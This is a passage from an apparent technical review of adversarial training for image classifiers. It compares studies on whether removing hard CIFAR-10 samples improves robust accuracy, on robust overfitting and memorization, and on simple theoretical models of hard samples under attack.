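Removing a smaller share of the hardest images even raised robust accuracy slightly above the full-dataset result, for both PGD and TRADES on CIFAR-10 and for TRADES on the other two datasets. With the hardest 20% of CIFAR-10 removed, robust accuracy went from 48.12% to 48.24% with PGD training and from 48.18% to 49.35% with TRADES. Another table in the same paper gives the robust accuracy of the TRADES network trained on the full dataset as 48.58% instead of 48.18%, so a change of a few tenths of a point doesn't mean much. There is good evidence that adversarial training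 can do without these images, but it is much less clear from this experiment that they do any harm.

Lee and colleagues found a clearer gain on the larger WideResNet-28-10. They removed 10,000 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10, from either end of the difficulty ranking:

| Removed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (A³) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

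This experiment directly measures how much two groups of samples matter. Training on the easiest fifth as well adds 2.1 points of robust accuracy and makes no real difference to standard accuracy. Including the hardest fifth adds 2.5 points of standard accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by 1.6 points. Robust and standard accuracy therefore depend on opposite ends of the ranking, even within a single adversarially trained network. With 40,000 images, keeping the easy ones is still better for robustness than keeping the hard ones, so any switching point for adversarial training would have to be above that size.

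When they varied the share removed from 0 to 35%, robust accuracy peaked at about 20% and then declined. The gain also depended on the attack budget. The following table gives the change in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in points, from removing the hardest 10%:

| Budget | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 8/255 | +0.76 | +0.56 |
| ε = 4/255 | +0.68 | −0.18 |
| ε = 2/255 | −0.34 | −0.60 |

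At a perturbation budget of ε = 2/255, the hardest tenth of the training samples appears to help robustness a little. This makes sense because adversarial training becomes standard training as ε goes to zero, so the samples that help each should become more similar as the budget shrinks. A claim that hard samples hurt robustness should therefore specify the budget.

At 8/255, Lee and colleagues repeated the 10% removal with both training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. Robust accuracy under A³ rose and standard accuracy fell in all eight cases. The robust accuracy gains ranged from 0.03 points, for PGD training on STL-10, to 5.67 points, for PGD training on SVHN, and six were below one point. Lee and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so any one small gain could be noise, but gains in all eight cases would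 be surprising if removal had no effect.

### Classes and the composition of the training set

Much of the gain seems to depend on which classes the removed images come from. Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 in two ways, either from the dataset as a whole or as the hardest 10% of each class. They used TRADES, which reaches 54.08% robust accuracy on the full dataset, and tried four difficulty scores:

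| Difficulty score | Robust accuracy, hardest overall removed | Robust accuracy, hardest of each class removed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency score (standard training) | 54.25 | 53.97 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 54.45 | 54.01 |
| EL2N | 54.28 | 54.07 |
| Error count | 54.64 | 54.22 |

With balanced removal, the change is negligible, between −0.11 and +0.14 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that balancing makes removal less effective. Some classes are harder than others, particularly under attack, so removing the same number of images from each class leaves some harmful images in and takes some harmless ones out. They criticize the balanced subsets used by Liu and colleagues for this reason.

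A change in class balance could also explain these numbers. Removing the hardest images overall leaves relatively fewer cats and more trucks in the training set. The PGD-trained network of Lee and colleagues has a robust accuracy of about 68% on the five easier classes and 36% on the five harder ones. If the new mix makes a network favour the easier classes, its average robust accuracy could rise even if no cat image was harmful to train on. Measuring robust accuracy for each class after removal would show whether this happened. The paper reports this check for its label-softening method, which improved both groups of classes, but not for removal.

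Removing the images that the consistency score ranks as hardest gave the smallest gain in robust accuracy of any score tested, 0.17 points compared with 0.56 for error counts. It also reduced standard accuracy the least, by 0.3 points compared with 1.6. This suggests that the images that are hard in standard training are not quite the ones whose removal helps adversarial training most, but a difference of 0.4 points between single runs is weak evidence.

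The composition of the training set also matters for interpreting the experiment that opens Lee and colleagues' paper. In it, removing hard images raised test accuracy in both standard and PGD training, with a larger gain in PGD training. But they first trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on a mixture of the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 random ones, rather than on the full training set. They then continued training on either the whole mixture or only the random 5,000. The attack budget was about 4/255.

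Those 5,000 images make up 10% of the full CIFAR-10 training set, but at least half of the training data here. The experiment shows that too many hard images can hurt both kinds of training, but not that standard training on the full set would improve without its hardest tenth. The results of Paul and colleagues suggest leaving out far fewer.

A follow-up with the 10,000 hardest images and 10,000 random ones tested only PGD training. After the learning rate was cut, robust accuracy fell if training continued on all the images or only the hard ones, but rose if it continued on only the random ones.

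### Does removal still help with early stopping?

Liu and colleagues are more sceptical about removing hard samples. They trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on the easiest 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 images of CIFAR-10 and on all 50,000. From the test curves, they concluded that the network still benefits from the harder images, provided training stops early. They found the same on SVHN. They call removal "not the optimal choice" and say it would be better to use the hard samples adaptively.

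Lee and colleagues also think that removal isn't optimal, but for a different reason: the best cut-off changes with the dataset and the budget, and there is no easy way to find it. The actual disagreement is about whether the hardest images help or hurt robustness at the best checkpoint. The experiments differ in several ways that could affect the answer:

| | Liu and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
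|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 variant, some WideResNets | WideResNet-28-10 |
| When removal happens | Before training | Before training | Mostly after epoch 90 |
| Checkpoint | Whole training curve | Best and last | Mostly best |
| Attack | Apparently PGD | AutoAttack and others | A³ and PGD |
| Difficulty score | Average loss under PGD | Errors under PGD, ten runs | Mostly error count in the same run |
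| Classes in the removed group | Balanced | Not stated | Mostly unbalanced |

The choice of checkpoint makes a large difference to the size of the gain. Lee and colleagues report robust accuracy at both the final and the best checkpoint for PGD training with and without the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10:

| | Final checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 46.07 | 51.80 |
| Hardest 10% removed | 48.81 | 52.56 |

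Removing the images adds 2.7 points at the final checkpoint but only 0.8 at the best one. These two figures are only roughly comparable, because the images were removed before training for the first and after 90 epochs for the second. Early stopping on the full dataset adds 5.7 points, about twice the gain from removal at the final checkpoint. That gain therefore comes mostly from reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping already does.

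Dong and colleagues found supporting evidence by removing images from CIFAR-10, hardest first. Robust overfitting disappeared once they had removed about 30% of the images in PGD training, or 50% with TRADES. Removing images at random didn't eliminate it.

The choice of attack probably also explains a good part of the disagreement. Dong and colleagues repeated their experiment five times with the hardest 20% of CIFAR-10 removed, and tested the networks with several attacks. Under PGD, the network trained on the full dataset appeared about two points more robust than the one trained on the reduced dataset, even when the attack took 1,000 steps. There was no clear difference under Square Attack and RayS, neither of which uses gradients. Under AutoAttack, and under adversarial examples made for a different network, the full-data network was sometimes less robust.

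Lee and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Removing the hardest 10% of training images lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 56.44% to 56.18% but raised it under A³ from 51.80% to 52.56%. With TRADES, accuracy also fell slightly under PGD and rose under A³. Including hard images in the training set makes PGD a less effective attack on the finished network, so PGD overstates the network's robustness.

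Dong and colleagues traced the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack to hard images from classes that resemble each other. They started with 10,000 easy images and added a few hundred hard ones. Adding hard images of only aeroplanes or only ships barely widened the gap. Adding hard images of both widened it a lot, but adding hard images of aeroplanes and horses, which share few features, did not. They suggest that ambiguous images from similar classes distort the loss around the training samples, which makes it harder for gradient attacks to find adversarial examples.

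Liu and colleagues appear to have plotted error under PGD, the attack used in training. If so, the harder images would be expected to look useful even if they gave no benefit under AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues also balanced the classes, and Lee and colleagues found no gain either when they balanced removal across classes. The two groups' results are therefore compatible.

Results conflict more seriously for large networks. Dong and colleagues removed the hardest 20% of CIFAR-10 and trained WideResNets of increasing depth with a perturbation budget of 12/255. Removal helped the smallest network most, helped less as the networks grew, and harmed WideResNet-34-10. They argue that small networks have trouble learning hard images under attack, while large ones have enough capacity to benefit from them. But Lee and colleagues found that removing 20% improved WideResNet-28-10, which is nearly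 as large as WideResNet-34-10, by 1.6 points.

Different difficulty scores probably don't explain this. Dong and colleagues took their ranking from the smaller ResNet-18, but rankings barely change with architecture under PGD training. Unbalanced classes might explain part of it. Timing seems to me the most likely reason. Lee and colleagues trained on the full dataset for 90 epochs, then removed the hard images shortly before the learning-rate cut, which is when robust overfitting usually begins. Their network could learn from the hard images early on and train without them later, whereas a network trained without them from the start loses any early benefit. Training the same large network with early and with late removal and comparing the best checkpoints would test this, but none of the three papers does so.

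Training on the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 adds roughly nothing to the robustness of a small network at a perturbation budget of 8/255, when the network is tested at its best checkpoint with a strong attack. This does not show that hard images reduce robustness, and they may well improve it for larger networks or smaller budgets.

### The cost in standard accuracy

Removing the hardest images usually lowers standard accuracy, even when it doesn't lower robust accuracy. Dong and colleagues report both accuracies after removing the hardest 20% of CIFAR-10. The table lists the perturbation budget used in training, and the test budget is always 8/255.

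| Training | Standard accuracy, full → reduced | Robust accuracy, full → reduced |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 83.92 → 82.26 | 48.12 → 48.24 |
| PGD, ε = 12/255 | 76.08 → 77.85 | 48.95 → 49.22 |
| TRADES, ε = 8/255 | 81.73 → 78.16 | 48.18 → 49.35 |
| TRADES, ε = 12/255 | 76.56 → 73.53 | 45.40 → 46.85 |

In three of the four cases, standard accuracy falls by at least twice as much as robust accuracy rises. In the fourth, PGD training at 12/255, both rise. The perturbation budget there may be so large that trying to fit the hardest images interferes with learning the rest, but one pair of numbers isn't enough to establish that.

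These standard accuracies come from adversarially trained networks. Dong and colleagues also ran standard training on the same reduced datasets and compared its standard accuracy with that of adversarial training at the last checkpoint. On the full datasets, standard training had the higher standard accuracy, as usual. Its lead stayed the same or grew when they removed images at random, but shrank steadily when they removed the hardest images first. With only the easiest 10% left, the two kinds of training had about the same standard accuracy on all three datasets, and adversarial training with PGD was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

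Removing hard images lowers standard accuracy under standard training and usually under adversarial training too. When both fall, the gap between them can shrink only because standard training loses more, since hard images give it much of its lead. A smaller gap therefore does not mean that adversarial training can make a model robust without reducing its standard accuracy.

The size of this effect is uncertain because Lee and colleagues' results don't fit it well. On their 10,000 easiest images, a fifth of the dataset, standard training still scored 17 points higher than PGD training (78.46% against 61.63%). Lee and colleagues used a larger network and unbalanced classes, and may have chosen different easy images for each kind of training, but it isn't clear that these differences explain so large a gap.

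Switching to a better training method can also improve robustness more than removing hard images does. Trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the TRADES network of Lee and colleagues has 85.66% standard accuracy and 54.08% robust accuracy. Their PGD network trained without the 10,000 hardest images is worse on both, at 84.70% and 53.36%. Dong and colleagues warn against treating removal as a rival to existing defences. They use it to study what the samples do in training, and they expect it to lower standard accuracy because the discarded images are valuable for standard training.

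## When hard samples are fitted during training

If hard samples cause robust overfitting, robust test accuracy should start to fall when the network begins to fit them. Several groups have checked this by tracking easy and hard samples epoch by epoch.

### Learning curves for easy and hard samples

Liu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training set into ten groups by difficulty under PGD. They trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on the whole set and tracked the average loss of four groups: the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth and two in between. Early on, the loss fell much faster in the easiest group than in the others. Late in training, it fell fastest in the two harder groups, and robust test error rose over the same period. Activations in the last hidden layer were large for easy images early on, and those for hard images caught up only late in training.

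Part of this result follows from the definition of difficulty. The groups are based on each image's average loss over the whole run, so any image that the network fits early will have a low average and count as easy. The result is still informative because the network does eventually fit the hard groups, and robust test error rises when it does.

Lee and colleagues compared PGD training with standard training, tracking the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images of CIFAR-10 over 200 epochs. Under PGD, robust accuracy on the hardest images began to climb at epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped. Robust test accuracy began to fall quickly at the same point, while accuracy on the easiest images did not change. In standard training, test accuracy fell only marginally after the learning rate dropped. At intermediate perturbation budgets, accuracy rose more steeply on the hard images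 and fell more steeply on the test set as ε increased.

*On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports results for both kinds of training on a similar network, a PreAct ResNet-18. In standard training on CIFAR-10, test error rose by about 0.1 points between the best checkpoint and the last, from 4.70% to 4.84%. In adversarial training with PGD, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about 5 points, from 48.0% to 42.7%.

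The learning-rate drop makes these curves hard to interpret. Smaller steps let the network fit details it had been overshooting, and this affects every image it hasn't fitted yet. Two curves that turn at the same epoch may both be responding to the drop, without one causing the other.

### Memorization of the hardest images

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the network memorizes the hard images, meaning that it gets them right only if they are in the training set. The test has three steps:

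1. Take the 5,000 hardest images of CIFAR-10.
2. Train one network with PGD on all 50,000 images and another on the remaining 45,000.
3. Attack the 5,000 hard images and count how many each network still classifies correctly.

The network that had trained on the hard images classified up to 100% of them correctly, compared with 0% for the network that had not. Lee and colleagues then repeated the test with the 5,000 easiest images, and a network that had never seen them still classified a substantial share correctly under attack.

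This is a group version of Feldman and Zhang's memorization score, and the hard images score about the maximum. It probably exaggerates how much the network memorizes each image, because similar hard images are all left out of training together. The 0% means that the attack found a change to each photograph that made the second network misclassify it. The network may still have classified some of the clean photographs correctly.

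The test says nothing about whether memorizing these images is bad for the network, since memorized samples can still be useful. To see whether the hard images teach the network anything useful, Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels from the start of training. The table shows the accuracy of the final networks, with robust accuracy under A³:

| The 5,000 hardest images | PGD, standard | PGD, robust | TRADES, standard | TRADES, robust |
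|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 86.82 | 46.07 | 84.83 | 46.69 |
| Random labels | 82.31 | 45.67 | 82.11 | 46.15 |
| Removed | 85.99 | 48.81 | 84.71 | 48.78 |

With PGD training, random labels on the hard images lowered standard accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. Correct labels on these images are therefore hardly better for robustness than random ones, and the network is more robust when trained without the images. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest images, by contrast, made robust accuracy decline steadily through training.

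These results come from final checkpoints, after robust overfitting has already reduced robust accuracy. At the best checkpoint, the network has not yet fitted most of the hard images, so their labels could matter more or less there. But Lee and colleagues report that the robust accuracy curves with original and random labels behaved similarly during training, so a large difference at the best checkpoint is unlikely.

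### Atypical images in CIFAR-100

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, asked which test images benefit when an adversarially trained network memorizes atypical training images. They used Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores, which come from standard training. They called a training image atypical if its score was above 0.15, which is true of about 40% of CIFAR-100 training images, and typical if its score was below 0.02. They called a test image atypical if at least one atypical training image strongly influenced it.

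By the end of PGD training, a ResNet-18 classified nearly all the atypical training images correctly without an attack and about 80% of them under attack. A WideResNet-28-10 reached nearly 100% in both cases. Standard accuracy on the atypical test images gradually rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy on them stayed at around 10% throughout training, however well the network fitted the training images.

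Their results for two checkpoints from PGD training of a ResNet-18 show what the network gains and loses late in training. The checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, measured under PGD, comes just after the first learning-rate drop, and the one with the highest standard accuracy comes in the last epochs.

| Test images | Standard accuracy, best robust → best standard checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best robust → best standard checkpoint |
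|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 29.5 → 40.1 | 7.7 → 8.3 |
| Typical | 90.6 → 88.3 | 59.0 → 51.0 |
| All | 56.9 → 57.8 | 27.4 → 21.9 |

Late training helps the network classify unattacked atypical images but makes typical images easier to attack. Overall, standard accuracy rises by about one point and robust accuracy falls by more than five points.

The checkpoints alone can't show that the atypical images are responsible, so Xu and colleagues trained networks on all the typical images plus none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. On typical test images, the ResNet-18 trained without atypical images ended with 92% standard and 52% robust accuracy. With all of them, it ended with 85% and 44%, even though adding data normally helps. Adding the atypical images did no such harm in standard training. Accuracy on typical images still slipped slightly late in PGD training when the training set had no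 atypical images, so the atypical images account for most of the late decline but not all.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the harmful images are those that look like another class. For example, one atypical plate in CIFAR-100 closely resembles an apple. A network that learns to call it a plate, even under attack, will have trouble with real apples. As evidence, they report that the average cosine distance between the hidden features of typical images from different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 as they added atypical images. However, the formula they print is for cosine similarity, and if the numbers are similarities, the classes moved further apart. The explanation is plausible, but this measurement is weak evidence for it.

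*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of research on memorization, reports that the training images a standard network gets right and an adversarially trained one gets wrong tend to have high memorization scores. It also reports that adversarially trained networks tend to memorize more of their training samples than standard ones do, which could explain why they leak more private information about those samples. These findings seem to conflict, but they could both be true at different stages of training. Before the learning-rate drop, PGD training leaves many atypical images unfitted, but by the end a large network has fitted almost all of them.

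### Random labels on the whole dataset

The network seems to have enough capacity to fit hard images under attack, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain why they do so little for robustness. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested this by giving every CIFAR-10 image a random label. (This is Yinpeng Dong, not the Dong of the removal experiments.) A WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images, both clean and under attack. With PGD training, the same network failed to learn the random labels, although both methods reach nearly 100% on the true labels.

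The reason seems to be the order in which the two methods learn. For about the first 25 epochs, TRADES raised accuracy on the clean images while accuracy under attack stayed flat, and only then did it start to fit the perturbed images. PGD training has no clean loss and must fit the perturbed images from the start. Dong, Xu and colleagues proved that when the weights move from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, the gradient of the PGD loss $J$ can change by more than the gradient of the clean loss $L$:

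$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\rVert \le \lVert \nabla_\theta L(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)\rVert + 2\varepsilon K$$

Here $K$ limits how fast the clean gradient changes with the input. The last term doesn't shrink as the step between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ shrinks, so even a tiny update can leave the next gradient pointing in a different direction. A test of this explanation began with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the PGD loss. The network then learned the random labels.

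Completely random labels can't improve any kind of test accuracy, so this experiment only tests what a network can memorize. For true labels, Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that memorization causes robust overfitting. The training label puts 100% of the probability on one class, which is too high for an image near the boundary between two classes, because an allowed perturbation can make it look like either. In adversarial training, such a label acts like a noisy one, even if the annotator was right.

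The paper offers two pieces of evidence. Robust overfitting doesn't occur when ε is small, and two networks trained from different random seeds largely agree on which images have a high adversarial loss (Kendall rank correlation of 0.85). Both findings are consistent with the argument, but neither tests it.

Their remedy provides a better test. It keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalizes the network for departing from it, which makes it harder for the network to become suddenly confident about an image late in training. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.7% to 50.6% at the best checkpoint and from 41.8% to 49.6% at the last. Standard accuracy fell by 1.4 and 2.0 points, respectively. This agrees with the CIFAR-100 results, in which memorization slightly raises standard accuracy but reduces robustness. But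 the penalty applies to every image, so the result can't show that fitting the hard ones is what reduces robustness.

### The small-loss account

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that samples with a small loss cause robust overfitting. They had observed that with a weak attack, nearly all training images have a small loss and there is no robust overfitting, while with a strong attack, the losses spread out and overfitting appears. To find out whether the large-loss or the small-loss images were responsible, they removed each group in turn while training a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

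Overfitting normally began at around epoch 100. Removing images with a large loss just before then left the overfitting largely unchanged, but removing images with a small loss, starting at the beginning of training, eliminated it. The same results held on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with an ℓ2 budget, and with a larger network.

In the method that Yu and colleagues built on this result, the threshold for a "small" loss on CIFAR-10 is 1.5. At that loss, the network gives the correct class a probability of $e^{-1.5} \approx 22\%$, compared with 10% and a loss of 2.3 for guessing among the ten classes. An image can therefore have a "small" loss while the network is still quite unsure about it.

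Moreover, loss at one moment is different from difficulty over a whole run. Here are three invented images, with a learning-rate drop halfway through:

| Image | Loss before the drop | Loss after the drop | Average loss | Difficulty over the run | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Low | Small |
| Hard, fitted late | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | High | Small |
| Hard, never fitted | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | High | Large |

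Liu and colleagues would say the image in the middle row contributes to overfitting because it is hard, while Yu and colleagues would say it does so because its loss is small. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because Yu and colleagues found that the overfitting came mainly from images whose loss became small after the drop, not from those whose loss was already small before it. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the network becomes more robust as training goes on, so the attack on some images becomes too weak for the network to learn anything from it.

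The way images are removed also makes the accounts easier to reconcile. In each batch, an image whose loss is below the threshold doesn't contribute to the update, but it comes back if its loss later rises above the threshold. The rule therefore acts more like a minimum loss for every image than like a smaller dataset. It prevents the network from becoming confident about any image, including the hard ones it would otherwise memorize late in training.

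The experiment on large-loss images is harder to reconcile with the hard-sample account. At epoch 100, hard images are the ones with a large loss, so removing them should reduce overfitting. Yu and colleagues may have removed too few. Dong, Liu and Shang found that overfitting under PGD training disappeared only after they removed about 30% of CIFAR-10, and Liu and colleagues found that the network also fits moderately hard images late in training.

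A result from Dong, Xu and colleagues points the other way. To avoid noisy labels, they tried Co-teaching, in which two networks each pick the low-loss samples for the other to train on. It reduced the drop in AutoAttack accuracy between the best and last checkpoints from 5.9 points to 1.1. This is what we would expect if high-loss images caused the overfitting, though training two networks together may help for other reasons.

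### Small-loss images under AutoAttack

A more serious problem for the small-loss account is that the benefit of removing these images depends on the attack. Lin and colleagues, who share an author with Yu and colleagues, removed images with a clean loss below 1.5 from epoch 100 onwards. Yu and colleagues kept the images but tried two ways of making them harder to fit. One scales their loss up to 1.5, and the other shifts the network's weights in a direction that raises their loss before each update. All the networks in the table are PreAct ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

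| Training | PGD, best → last | AutoAttack, best → last |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, plain PGD training | 52.33 → 45.16 | 48.02 → 42.70 |
| Lin and colleagues, small-loss images removed | 55.48 → 52.52 | 42.87 → 32.90 |
| Yu and colleagues, plain PGD training | 52.29 → 44.43 | 47.99 → 42.08 |
| Yu and colleagues, loss scaled up | 56.90 → 56.87 | 28.12 → 26.93 |
| Yu and colleagues, weights shifted | 58.48 → 57.65 | 50.70 → 50.32 |

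Removing small-loss images raises final robust accuracy by 7 points under PGD but lowers it by 10 under AutoAttack. Removal also makes robust overfitting worse as measured by AutoAttack, with the drop from the best to the last checkpoint growing from 5 points to 10. Lin and colleagues suggest that removal throws away useful information. Scaling up the loss does even more damage under AutoAttack, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves the network sensitive to attacks that rescale its outputs.

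Shifting the weights works under AutoAttack, and accuracy barely declines late in training. But adversarial weight perturbation, an earlier method that shifts the weights to raise the loss on all images, reached 49.9% at its best checkpoint and 49.7% at its last in the same tests. Singling out the small-loss images adds less than a percentage point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from shifting the weights, and the evidence that small-loss images in particular cause overfitting is fairly weak under a strong attack.

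Lin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in standard training. After the learning-rate drop at epoch 150, the share of images with a loss below 0.2 jumped by 20%. Removing all images below that threshold reduced the final test error from 4.84% to 4.63%. Removing only those whose loss had become small after the drop reduced it to 4.42%, while removing only those that had been easy all along raised it to 5.57%. So continuing to train on images that the network fits late seems to be slightly harmful in standard training too. The two kinds of training differ in how much the late-fitted images matter, perhaps more than in which images are fitted late.

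The earlier comparison of standard and PGD rankings changed both the network and the images. Lin and colleagues also ranked the training images twice on the same adversarially trained network, once by loss on the clean version and once by loss on the perturbed version, and divided each ranking into tenths. The lowest-loss tenths overlapped by about 90%, compared with 10% by chance. At least for the easiest images, perturbation hardly changes the ranking, so the gap between standard and PGD rankings probably comes mainly from the change of network.

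### Timing and removal

Learning curves can rule out some explanations for a fall in robust test accuracy. If the fall had started long before the network fitted the hard images, fitting them couldn't have caused it. But the curves can't show that fitting them did cause it, because the learning-rate drop changes so much at once. Testing that requires removing the images from training, and the timing of the removal matters.

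Once a network has fitted an image, removing that image from training has little effect on the fit. When Lin and colleagues removed all the low-loss images in standard training, the loss on those fitted late rose by only about 0.01. Late removal therefore tests whether further training on an image helps, and by then the image may already have helped or harmed the network. Removing images shortly before the drop, as Lee and colleagues mostly did, tests only the effect of fitting them late. Measuring an image's importance requires leaving it out from the start.

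Lee and colleagues wrote down a score that would compare the importance of a single image $i$ for the two goals. With $D$ as the full training set, it is

$$\big[A_{\text{std}}(D) - A_{\text{std}}(D \setminus i)\big] - \big[A_{\text{rob}}(D) - A_{\text{rob}}(D \setminus i)\big]$$

An image scores high if it improves standard accuracy in standard training but lowers robust accuracy in adversarial training or leaves it unchanged. The score was not computed, because that would require retraining without each image in turn. One adversarial run of 200 epochs took 47 hours on a single graphics card, so 50,000 runs, one for each image, would take about 270 years. Even then, the effect of one image would be much smaller than the random variation between runs.

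## What theory says about hard samples under attack

In a simple enough mathematical model, we can calculate a sample's importance instead of measuring it. Lee et al. and Liu et al. both prove theorems that aim to explain why hard samples do more damage in adversarial training than in standard training. Other theorems show that robust learning needs more data than standard learning, so it is odd that some of the data does harm.

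### How an attack changes the loss near the boundary

Lee and colleagues begin with a logistic classifier. It gives class +1 the probability $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the weight vector $w$ has length 1. The number $w\cdot x+b$ is then the distance of a sample from the decision boundary. For a sample of class +1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has length

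$$\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot x+b)\big)\,\lVert x\rVert$$

The first factor, the error term, is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. An attack moves every sample a distance ε towards the boundary. Since the sigmoid σ is steep near zero and flat far away from it, the same move raises the error term much more for a sample that was already close. With ε = 1:

| Distance from boundary | Error term, no attack | Error term, attack | Ratio |
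|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard) | 0.378 | 0.622 | 1.6 |
| 4 (easy) | 0.018 | 0.047 | 2.6 |
| *Difference* | *0.360* | *0.575* | |

According to the theorem, the attack widens the difference in gradient length whenever ε is below $(d_1+d_2)/2$, the midpoint of the two distances (2.25 in the example). The proof also assumes that all inputs have about the same length and that the model gets the hard sample right before the attack.

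The difference stops growing at the midpoint. Beyond it, the attack has pushed the hard sample so far onto the wrong side that its error term levels off near 1, and the easy sample's error term starts to catch up. The difference is symmetric around the midpoint, so it stays above its no-attack value until ε reaches $d_1+d_2$, or 4.5 here. The stated condition is therefore stricter than necessary.

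The theorem is about differences, however, and the ratios show the opposite pattern. Under attack, the easy sample's error term grows by a factor of 2.6 and the hard one's by only 1.6. The hard sample therefore pulls harder on the weights than it does without an attack, but its share of the two samples' combined gradient length falls from 95% to 93%.

This model also can't explain why the standard and PGD rankings differ, because every sample moves by the same distance and the order stays the same. It does explain why scores such as EL2N spread out as the budget grows.

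### A feature that works only in training

The gradient argument holds the weights fixed, so it shows that hard samples get harder but not that training on them does harm. For that, Lee and colleagues extend the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which some features of the input survive an attack and others don't. They add a memorization feature, which stands for whatever a network uses to recognize one particular training image. The table gives the average value of each feature for a sample with label $y$ (+1 or −1):

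| Feature | Normal sample | Hard sample in training | Unseen hard sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (one) | $\eta y$ | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust (many) | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |
| Memorization (one) | 0 | $\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |

Features with a non-zero average also have normal noise with variance 1. The budget ε lies between $\beta\eta$ and $\eta$, so an attack can reverse the average of a weak feature but not that of a strong one.

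Adversarial training on $m$ normal and $n$ hard samples gives the non-robust features no weight. The other two get

$$w_{\text{rob}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

Adding hard samples therefore moves weight from the robust feature to the memorization feature. As a result, Lee and colleagues prove, robust accuracy falls on both normal and hard test samples as $n$ grows, while standard accuracy falls on normal samples and rises on hard ones.

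The result for normal samples depends on the bias $b$, the constant that the classifier adds to its score. A normal sample has no memorization feature, so its score is $w_{\text{rob}}x_{\text{rob}}+b$. If $b=0$, only the sign of $x_{\text{rob}}$ matters, however small its weight. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Standard accuracy on normal samples is then $\Phi(\eta)$ and robust accuracy is $\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon)$, and neither contains $n$. With a bias, robust accuracy becomes

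$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon+g)+\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon-g)\big], \qquad g = \frac{|b|\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{m}$$

More hard samples mean less weight on the robust feature, so a fixed bias counts for more and accuracy drops.

The proof assumes that the bias $b$ isn't zero, but nothing in the model makes it nonzero. The two classes are mirror images and equally common, so a bias of zero is always among the best choices. The effect is also very small. With $\eta=2$, $\varepsilon=1$ and a fairly large bias of 0.5, making a tenth of the training set hard lowers robust accuracy on normal samples from 81.23% to 81.20%. Lee and colleagues' removal experiments showed much larger changes.

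The result for hard test samples has the same problem. With no bias, standard accuracy on them is $\Phi(\beta\eta)$ and robust accuracy is $\Phi(\beta\eta-\varepsilon)$, which is below one half. Both formulas hold for any $n \geq 1$, so a single hard training sample would have the same effect as a thousand.

The calculation also assumes the attacker can't change a feature that is zero in a given sample. If the attacker could do so at test time, then with the weights above and no bias, robust accuracy on normal samples would be $\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon-n\varepsilon/m)$, which does fall as $n$ grows. But if the attacker could also do so in training, the model would usually give no weight to the memorization feature. The feature's average strength over the training set is $n\eta/(m+n)$, and adversarial training gives it weight only if this exceeds $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is half of $\eta$,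 more than half of the training set would have to be hard for the feature to get any weight.

Much of the conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. Lee and colleagues assume that a hard sample has no robust feature, and that its memorization feature resists attack in training but not at test time. If so, a model can't learn anything from hard samples that would help it resist attacks at test time. Their memorization test supports the assumption for the hardest images in CIFAR-10. They need the bias only to show that hard samples also damage performance on normal ones.

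In a more realistic, graded version of the model, the robust feature has average $\alpha\eta y$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a sample counts as hard when $\alpha\eta\le\varepsilon$. Raising the attack budget $\varepsilon$ makes more samples hard, which fits the finding that removing hard samples helps at 8/255 but not at 2/255.

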